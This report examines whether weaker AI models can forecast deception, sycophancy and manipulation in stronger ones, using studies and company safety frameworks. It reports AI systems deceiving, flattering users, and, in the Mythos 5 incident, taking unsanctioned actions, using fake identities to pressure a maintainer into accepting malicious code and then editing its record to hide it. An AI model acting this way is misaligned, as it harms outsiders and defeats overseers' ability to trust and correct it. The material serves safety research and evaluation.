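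In this case someone did look for the ability in weaker models, using the same test in the same week. But the ability may have emerged less suddenly than it appears. Hagendorff treats the older model's 63% average as chance, although a model that guessed would very rarely exceed 57% over 480 or more answers. The answers aren't fully independent, because the variants share a few plots, but the older model may well have had a weak form of the ability.

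The scoring could also exaggerate a jump, because the models always gave their most probable answer. If a model's probability of choosing the deceptive option rises from 45% to 55%, its recorded answer switches from honest to deceptive, though little has changed. Recording the probabilities would have revealed smaller changes, and might have shown the older models becoming more likely to choose the deceptive option.

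The trend reversed on the harder stories. An older GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, scored 48%, about chance. ChatGPT averaged only 5%, apparently because it treated these stories like the simple ones and pointed to the wrong room, which a suspicious burglar would see through. GPT-4 averaged 37%, or 71% when it reasoned step by step. A forecaster with results from only the two weaker models would have predicted that this kind of deception was disappearing. This is the U-shaped pattern that Wei, Kim and colleagues described, with ChatGPT doing the easier version of the task instead of the harder one.

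Performance depended almost as much on the prompt as on the model. GPT-4 scored 12% on the harder room story when it wasn't asked to reason step by step, and anyone who ran only that test would probably have concluded that it lacked the ability. If the next model reasoned step by step by default, the ability would have seemed new to that model.

Hagendorff also tested a likely precursor, the ability to predict what a person with certain beliefs will do. ChatGPT correctly predicted the behaviour of someone who expected a trick 86% of the time in the room story and 94% in the box story, but it almost never used that knowledge to deceive the suspicious burglar. Its success on the precursor wrongly suggested that ChatGPT itself would deceive him, but was a reasonably good warning about GPT-4.

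These scores measure ability, since deceiving a burglar is the right thing to do. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and any reason to deceive, GPT-4 misled people in 0.4% of room stories and 23% of box stories, compared with 9% and 36% for ChatGPT. After a prompt that encouraged ruthless self-interest, GPT-4's rates rose to 60% and 91%, and ChatGPT's to 53% and 49%. The stronger model, GPT-4, deceived less often than ChatGPT without that prompt but more often with it, so testing under only one condition would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

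According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), it remains unclear what caused the improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The possible causes it lists are larger models, memorised text from larger datasets and newer training methods.

Later work suggests that deception is less confined to the strongest models than the burglar stories implied. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games. Each model chose an action and wrote a message to the other player, without being told to deceive. A false message could win points in some games but not in others, where the players' interests matched, nothing was at stake or the other player had already moved.

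All 18 models misreported their own action under at least some conditions. They generally did so more often when it could help them, and models that reasoned better tended to misreport more often. A weak model may misreport its action out of confusion, but confusion shouldn't depend on whether a lie would help. Being able to compare the conditions therefore makes the games a better way to look for early signs of deception than the burglar stories. But the oldest models in the study come from the period of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 had a weaker form of the same tendency.

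### Following wrong hints in mathematics

A weakness can look new because the test is too hard for older models to show it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with a wrong hint and counted how often they adopted the hinted answer. On 100 hard problems, GPT-3.5 never did and GPT-5.1 did eight times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

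Someone who ran only this test would report that a new kind of sycophancy had emerged. The results for 500 easier problems suggest otherwise.

| Model | Hard problems | Easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no checker | 0% | 68% to 87% |
| GPT-3.5, with another model checking its work | 0% | 24% to 32% |
| GPT-5.1, no checker | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, with another model checking its work | 3% to 4% | 0.2% to 0.4% |

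The second row is the fairest comparison for GPT-3.5, since the first row uses different prompts for the two sets of problems. Either way, the older model already had the weakness, and without a checker it had far more of it than GPT-5.1. (One other version of the checking procedure reduced GPT-3.5's rate on the easier problems to zero, so the exact figures depend heavily on the setup.)

When given wrong hints on the hard problems, GPT-3.5 got 57 wrong but never gave the hinted answer. GPT-5.1 got 24 wrong and gave the hinted answer in a third of those cases. Chang suggests that following a wrong hint on a hard problem takes some skill, because the model has to find a plausible way to get from its own working to the hinted number. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a model can also copy a hint without justifying it, and GPT-3.5 evidently did something like that on the easier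 problems.

Sycophancy therefore either appeared for the first time in GPT-5.1 or fell steeply, depending on which problems the tester chose. Wu and colleagues' contact puzzles had the opposite flaw of being too easy for stronger models. A zero from a weaker model means little unless a test of this kind covers a range of difficulties.

The type of pressure also matters. In another experiment, Chang asked models to judge claims about cause and effect. Most held firm when a user argued for a flawed claim. When the user only suspected a mistake and asked the model to reconsider, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct answers, GPT-4 Turbo 38%, GPT-3.5 21% and GPT-5.2 13%. If the savings developer tested the adviser only against customers who argue, the adviser might seem resistant to pressure but then withdraw a correct warning about the penalty when a real customer asked whether it was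 sure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, describes what went wrong.

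The update combined several changes to post-training that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

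The trial with users was particularly unlikely to reveal the problem. If people enjoy flattery, it will raise the model's score in a trial that measures whether they like the model, and training on their ratings will already have pushed the model toward flattery. The savings developer would make the same mistake by using a customer satisfaction survey to check an adviser trained on customer satisfaction.

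OpenAI changed what it rewarded in training and didn't test for sycophancy, the most obvious side effect. The flattery didn't come from a much larger model gaining a new ability. Earlier chatbots could already flatter people, and researchers had been measuring sycophancy since at least 2022.

Experiments on a weaker model, published about six months earlier, had provided a fairly specific warning. Williams and colleagues had trained a small Llama model for simulated users' approval. OpenAI couldn't have used their result to predict how sycophantic GPT-4o would become, but it did identify the incentive and the resulting strategies. It also suggests that an ordinary sycophancy test might not have been enough, since the trained models' scores on public tests barely changed. OpenAI would have had a better chance of catching the problem by comparing the old and new versions on conversations with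 people who were angry, mistaken or about to do something rash.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, during one run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

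AISI had not told the model to deceive anyone, and said it had never before seen such attempts to manipulate real people. But the conditions were unusual, because the model had open internet access and AISI had turned off the developer's filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the model could do. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately, though the model sometimes overstepped even when its instructions were adequate.

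Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, not all of them manipulative. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs, which leaves 44 for the other five models, or about nine each. That is too few to rule out the same behavior, since a model that acted this way in 5% of runs would have a 63% chance of not doing so in any of nine runs.

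Internet access can't fully explain why the behaviour was new, because models in AISI's earlier cyber tests routinely had it too. But AISI had not been watching for this kind of behaviour in those tests, so "never previously observed" is weaker evidence than it sounds. AISI discovered the July incident when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and it has since started to check past evaluations for similar conduct. Its precautions were suited to weaker models. AISI acknowledges that it hadn't thought it necessary to tell models with safety training not to manipulate outsiders, and that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as capabilities advanced.

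An incident involving an earlier model can go unnoticed for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cyber test that had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The model did not manipulate anyone, so this is only a partial precedent for what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and that it found the relevant transcripts only in August. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious beyond the four incidents it already knew about. This is some evidence that such incidents were rare in its earlier models, at least in tests that Anthropic had records of.

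AISI later replayed the situation in simulation, the kind of test that could have revealed the tendency beforehand. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The model often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies produced similar results.

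Other models behaved similarly once researchers looked, so the behaviour probably doesn't depend on an ability that only Mythos 5 has. Evaluators might have seen early signs and dismissed them, because a model that calls its victims simulated appears to be playing along with an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes in its reasoning that the situation isn't real.

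Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but AISI (2026) found that they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the two investigations, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The replays therefore don't establish that the newer models wouldn't attack a real maintainer.

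In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. This behaviour had declined at Anthropic, so a regulator who generalised from Anthropic's models would have wrongly expected OpenAI's newer model to be safer.

### Which surprises came from new abilities

Most of the cases have more than one explanation, and the evidence for each differs.

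| Case | New ability | New opportunity | Changed training | Test not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the burglar | Probably | No | Possibly | A finer measure might have shown earlier progress |
| Following wrong hints on hard problems | Possibly, in justifying the hint | No | Unknown | Yes, if testers used only hard problems |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure on the maintainer | Possibly | Yes, compared with a chatbot that has no internet access | Unknown | Yes |

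Only the burglar stories provide fairly good evidence of a new ability, because Hagendorff gave the same test to weak and strong models and the difference was large. But some of that difference could have come from better post-training, and the older models may already have had some of the ability.

It is harder to tell whether the maintainer incident reflects a change in ability or in propensity. Keeping up several identities and responding to objections over a long run takes planning that GPT-3 certainly lacked, so ability must matter to some extent. But the relevant comparison is with the models just before Mythos 5, and there is little evidence about them. If they could have done the same but rarely did, the change was in propensity. Running the replay many times on each older model, with good elicitation, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

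These cases can't show how common each explanation is, because they are only the few surprises that came to light. Users complained about GPT-4o because its flattery was obvious, and AISI found the maintainer incident through an alarm about network traffic. Manipulation that caused no complaints and set off no alarms would not be in the table, and a stronger model is more likely to be capable of such unnoticed manipulation.

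## Forecasting methods checked against larger models

A surprise like the maintainer incident is easy to explain afterwards. A harder test is to use weaker models to forecast a number for a stronger one, then measure the stronger model and compare the result with the forecast. Researchers have begun to do this, or something close to it, for exam questions, dangerous instructions and safety monitors. Their forecasts are often accurate when the gap between the models is small, but nobody appears to have published such a forecast for manipulation.

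### When a new ability will appear

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created a trend by fine-tuning the models. A model that fails a task when its prompt contains a few examples may succeed after fine-tuning on a few thousand, so the ability appears in weaker models. More fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones.

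They measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss L, which is lower for stronger models, and fitted

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, A is how fast the score then rises, and E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

The constants come from fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data. Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 250. Each fourfold cut in data lowers the threshold by the same 0.1, so α is 1. Extending the line to the five examples in an ordinary prompt gives a threshold of about 1.62, which is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

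Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They then held back the strongest checkpoints to see how early a forecast would have worked.

| Task | What it tests | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
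| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

With all the 3-billion checkpoints included, every forecast fell within 0.1 units of loss of the true threshold, which was the researchers' standard for success. That standard is looser than it sounds. In a separate forecast for a difficult coding test, they estimated that Llama 2 would have to grow from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters to lower its loss by 0.15. At that scale, an error of 0.1 could mean being wrong about the necessary size by a factor of nearly three. (Nobody can check the coding forecast, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large.)

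The method also correctly ranked two sets of training data. OpenLLaMA has a second version trained on different text, and the method predicted from small models that this version's larger models would improve on MMLU sooner than those of the first. Developers need this kind of ranking to choose between training recipes, although this is only one comparison.

These forecasts were not blind, because the larger models already existed and the researchers compared several versions of their formula on the same four tasks. By contrast, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2024) forecast a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test before training began, with a deviation of 0.05%.

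Neither study forecast manipulation. Snell and colleagues mention deception only as a reason to want such forecasts. A developer of AI savings advisers could try the same method by fine-tuning small advisers on transcripts of a ten-step sale of an unsuitable account and recording when they start to succeed. This would forecast whether a larger adviser could carry out the sale, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The method also requires transcripts, so it works only for known strategies. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, which probably include long manipulations.

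Forecasting only four times ahead in compute is a serious limitation for a developer whose next model will use a hundred times as much compute as its last. The developer would first have to train a model with a quarter of the new one's compute. A checkpoint partway through the new model's own training might work instead, since models of different sizes behaved alike at the same loss. Snell and colleagues note that forecasts have reached a thousandfold further for abilities that small models already show to some degree. If manipulation works the same way, a developer could forecast flattery much further ahead than a strategy that no small model can yet carry out.

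### Rare behaviour in many conversations

A model can also do something new after release simply because many more people use it. Suppose the savings adviser invents a deadline in one chat out of 10,000. The chance that the developer sees this at least once in 1,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. The developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. In a million chats with customers, it would happen about 100 times.

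Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such behaviour from a test in which it never occurred. It has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the reply shows the behaviour, however small.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
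4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 customer questions. The riskiest 1% each produce an invented deadline at least 0.01% of the time, and the single riskiest does so 0.1% of the time. A line through these two points gives the forecasts below.

| How rare the question is | Chance that the adviser invents a deadline |
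|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They extrapolated to as many as a thousand times more queries than they had tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts for the single riskiest query, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

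They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast probability for the worst case was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points in the cases that matter most for a warning, where no test had yet made the model prefer the bad option. They did not test manipulation.

This method forecasts how a model will behave when it is used more, but not how a stronger model will behave, so a developer who trains a new adviser has to start the measurements again.

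The method would also be expensive to apply to manipulation. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability directly from the model. But an adviser can mislead a customer in thousands of ways, so the developer would have to generate many replies to each question and have a judge read them all. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any reply containing a key piece of information, and generated 100 to 500 replies per query. That was enough to predict correctly in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would produce such a reply more than half the time. In the savings example, however, 500 replies to the riskiest question would probably contain no invented deadline.

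### Forecasts that were too low

The one-in-10,000 adviser might have a tiny chance of inventing a deadline for any customer, or it might always invent one for a rare type of customer, such as someone recently bereaved. In the first case, the developer can detect the problem by generating more replies to the same test questions, but in the second, extra replies help only if the test includes that type of customer.

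Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show mathematically that the second case can make forecasts far too low. They then tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real conversations, using 85,601 user prompts marked as toxic. From only 44 prompts at a time, they forecast the highest probability, over a larger set of prompts, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They repeated each forecast 200 times with different random draws.

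For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger set. The table gives the ratio of the true probability to the forecast at the size where each model's forecasts were worst.

| Model family | True probability divided by forecast, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 8, 46, 26, 26, 28, 19 |
| Gemma 3 (0.27 to 27 billion parameters) | 55, 5, 34, 160, 246 |

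Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries, so some of this error probably comes from the small samples. But larger samples did not reliably fix it. For a closely related measure on the smallest Qwen model, forecasts were on average too low when made from 1,000 prompts and too high when made from 25,000.

The errors also didn't consistently grow or shrink with model size. A developer who checked the method on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model would have found it off by a factor of 5 at worst and might have trusted it for the 27-billion-parameter one, where it was off by a factor of 246. So a forecasting method that is accurate for a weaker model may not be accurate for a stronger one.

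Schwarzer and Niekum did not test manipulation either, but their result is worrying for attempts to forecast it. Williams and colleagues trained models that learned to mislead vulnerable users while treating everyone else well. If one user in 2,000 would trigger manipulation, a test with 1,000 random users has a 61% chance of including none of them, and extrapolating from the other users' results wouldn't reveal the problem.

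Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

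### Predictions recorded in advance

The most careful forecasts for larger models concern safety probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag content such as a harmful request. Wu and Wei studied probes on 20 models from five families in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026). They fitted curves to the smaller models in a family and recorded their prediction for each larger one before measuring it.

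They defined a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random pair of examples, one good and one bad, in the wrong order. With plenty of training examples for the probe, the error followed

error = A × N^(−α)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. For telling true statements from false ones with the Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of size cut the error by about 14%. It fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest.

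In three of the families, Wu and Wei had enough model sizes to predict the error of the next one up. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Extending a straight line through the two largest models already measured came within 0.02 in only 54%. Predictions for Qwen2.5 also improved with more data, from 7 of 12 within 0.02 using three smaller models to 10 of 12 using six.

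This is good evidence that a safety-relevant quantity can change predictably with size, partly because the researchers could not adjust their predictions afterwards. But the predicted Qwen2.5 models were only two to two and a half times as large as the next smaller model. An error of 0.02 also matters more for large models, where it can be a third of the predicted quantity.

Sycophancy was one of the six subjects. In each example, a user makes a claim and the assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. Wu and Wei wrote these conversations from templates, so their forecast describes how well a probe can recognise sycophancy in a larger model's internal activity, not how often the larger model would be sycophantic. The savings developer could use such a forecast to plan a monitor for the next adviser, but would still not know how much sycophancy the monitor will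 have to catch.

### Forecasting from the training data

Blank and colleagues found that training data could make a model sycophantic even though nothing in the data looked sycophantic, so it would be very useful to forecast the data's effects before training. In *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to do this that takes little compute. They run the model on the new data before training it and average its internal activity. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, which imitates some of the effect of training.

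They tried this on data that looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences, for example by making it more likely to name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
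| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of the four forecasts were close. The third got the direction right but missed almost all of a huge change, and the fourth got the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues consider the method reliable, which seems too generous given these results. They also reported the best result over a range of multiples, and a developer who didn't yet know the outcome might have chosen a different multiple.

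The method did no better on safety. The model gave unsafe replies to 40.8% of test prompts before training and 44.9% after training on ordinary instructions with no safety content. The forecast was 52.1%, which was further off than assuming no change would have been.

The forecasts are still somewhat useful as a warning, because they took about a fifth of the computing time of training and because searching the data for keywords or asking GPT-4o to read it revealed nothing. But the forecasts concern the same model before and after fine-tuning, and none was about manipulation.

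Barez and colleagues describe a related technique that does cover sycophancy. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Researchers can measure how far training examples point in the sycophantic direction and flag data that would make the model more sycophantic before they train on it. This is closer to what the savings developer needs, but it too predicts how new data will affect a given model, and a larger model trained on the same data might respond differently.

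### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. OpenAI says it takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write a replacement. It uses the rate of undesired behaviour in the new replies as its forecast, then compares that with the rate in real conversations after release.

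*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 cases, the replay's estimate was closer to the new model's true rate than the older model's rate was. In a study of GPT-5.4, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts.

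The older model's rate is the simplest forecast from a weaker model, so this comparison is one of the few direct tests of whether an earlier model's propensity predicts a later one's. The test is harsh on the older rate because it includes only rates that changed a lot, which guarantees that the older rate was badly wrong. The older rate was still the better forecast in 3 of the 11 cases. If the two methods were equally good, the replay would be more accurate in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time.

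These figures combine different kinds of misbehaviour and don't give a separate score for manipulation. The replay should be fairly good at catching flattery, which can appear in a single reply. It is probably worse at catching manipulation that the new model would build up over many turns, because the older model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Replays are hardest for models that use tools, because realistic behaviour then depends on files and outside services. The pressure on the software maintainer involved tool use.

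Replaying conversations also requires the new model to exist, so developers can use it to find problems before release but not before training. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't make such forecasts because users' conversations are private.

### The missing forecast

No published study seems to have used smaller models to forecast how often a larger model would manipulate people, or which strategies it would use, and then checked the forecast. The persuasion curve predicted how persuasive models with ten times the compute would be, and later results came close, but the later experiment was not designed to test that prediction. Barez and colleagues conclude that forecasting safety-relevant changes in ability remains underdeveloped.

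Part of the reason may be that manipulation rates are harder to measure. A probe's error is easy to measure on a fixed set of labelled examples, while a manipulation rate depends on the scenario, the simulated user and the judge. If any of these differs between the tests of the small and large models, nobody can tell whether the forecast or the measurement was wrong.

The savings developer could still run a small version. Before training a larger adviser, the developer could test three or more smaller ones on the same sales conversations, then write down a range for the larger one's rate of misleading replies and its effect on customers, and predict the order of the training recipes. The developer should also record a forecast of no change, since a method that can't beat that forecast isn't worth using. The developer would also have to decide in advance which errors matter most. Barez and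 colleagues describe research on forecasting whether a model will memorise private text, which supports avoiding missed cases above all, because a false alarm wastes only a small trial run while a miss means training a full model that leaks the text. The same reasoning applies to an adviser that lies about fees, as long as false alarms aren't so common that the developer starts to ignore them.

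## Testing models step by step: current practice and what it can catch

Nobody has a proven way to forecast manipulation, so developers mostly have to measure it in each new model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published rules for when to test models and what to test for. The three sets of rules differ a lot in how they treat manipulation, and a developer could follow any set carefully and still miss a gradual increase.

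### What prompts a test, and whether it covers manipulation

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research.

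None of these triggers is a fixed amount of compute. In October 2024, Anthropic had such a trigger, which called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic found led its teams to test often rather than well.

The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, catastrophic sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic explains that the policy deals with catastrophic risks, and that its usage rules and its research on social effects deal with other harms. This is a sensible way to keep the policy manageable, but a large rise in persuasiveness alone would not oblige Anthropic to publish anything under it. Manipulation is covered only indirectly, because a developer arguing that its models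 won't commit sabotage would probably need evidence that they have no propensity to deceive or manipulate users.

Google DeepMind has had a threshold for manipulation since September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is young. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, reasoning that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

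The company runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. After later rounds of post-training, it checks whether the model has improved enough to need another. As a safety margin, it sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, intended to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

The check on later versions is the weak point for catching manipulation, since it relies on measures such as a model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. The two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness even though they were supposedly equal in scale, so this check could miss a similar update. Google DeepMind may also rerun light versions of its warning tests at this stage, which would help if they include manipulation.

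It is also hard to tell when a model has reached the threshold, because the definition contains no number. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said that its manipulation tests involve human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to research by Akbulut and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds on public policy than information cards did. Assessors might disagree about whether that difference is substantial. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

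OpenAI has gone in the opposite direction. Its first framework, a beta, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability even though its recent models had already reached "medium" risk.

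OpenAI now counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

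There is a reasonable case for this, since persuasion fits badly on a list of immediate or irreversible harms. Most of the AI's effect in the contest with expert debaters had faded within months. But rules on use don't measure whether the next model is more persuasive, and a ban on political campaigning would not protect someone choosing a savings account. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for research. He considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters because post-training can change persuasiveness so much.

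OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o ten days after the date on the new framework. Keeping the persuasion category probably wouldn't have prevented this, because testing how well a model argues doesn't show whether it flatters people.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have also influenced regulation, including the EU's AI Act. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers do a full assessment before release and lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute or time. They largely decide how far apart those points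 are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, so each has agreed to assess manipulation whether or not its own framework covers it.

The savings adviser would still not fit well into most of these rules. Google DeepMind classes harmful manipulation as misuse, which implies that a person is using the model against others. No such person is involved when an adviser learns to hide the withdrawal penalty because hiding it raises sales. The harm to each customer is also small, so the developer would have to write its own rule for this case.

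### What happens after a warning

A test that finds a problem helps only if the developer acts on it. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. It still commits to delaying highly capable models in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead, and says it would consider pausing in others.

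Google DeepMind also considers competitors' models. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it may judge that releasing its own model adds little risk. Each company's reasoning is sensible, but it makes a warning less likely to lead to a response. Persuasive ability is already widespread, so a developer could nearly always find a rival with a comparable model.

### How many people a test needs

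Suppose a developer adopts the old fourfold trigger and wants to know whether each new model is more persuasive than the last. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold increase adds

1.59 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.96 points

To compare two models, the developer assigns people at random to talk to one or the other. The number needed for each model is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the expected difference and σ is the standard deviation of people's final opinions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally persuasive, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. If σ is 20 points on the 100-point scale, which is an assumption, the test needs about 6,850 people for each model.

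| Increase in compute | Expected gain | People per model | People needed to cover a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.48 points | 27,400 | 364,000 |
| 4 times | 0.96 points | 6,850 | 45,500 |
| 10 times | 1.59 points | 2,480 | 9,900 |
| 100 times | 3.18 points | 620 | 1,200 |

The last column assumes that the developer recruits new people to compare each model with its predecessor. Going from fourfold to twofold steps halves the expected gain per step, which quadruples the sample each test needs. It also doubles the number of tests, so the total sample is eight times as large. A single test of a twofold step would take about 55,000 people, roughly 70% of the number in the largest study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

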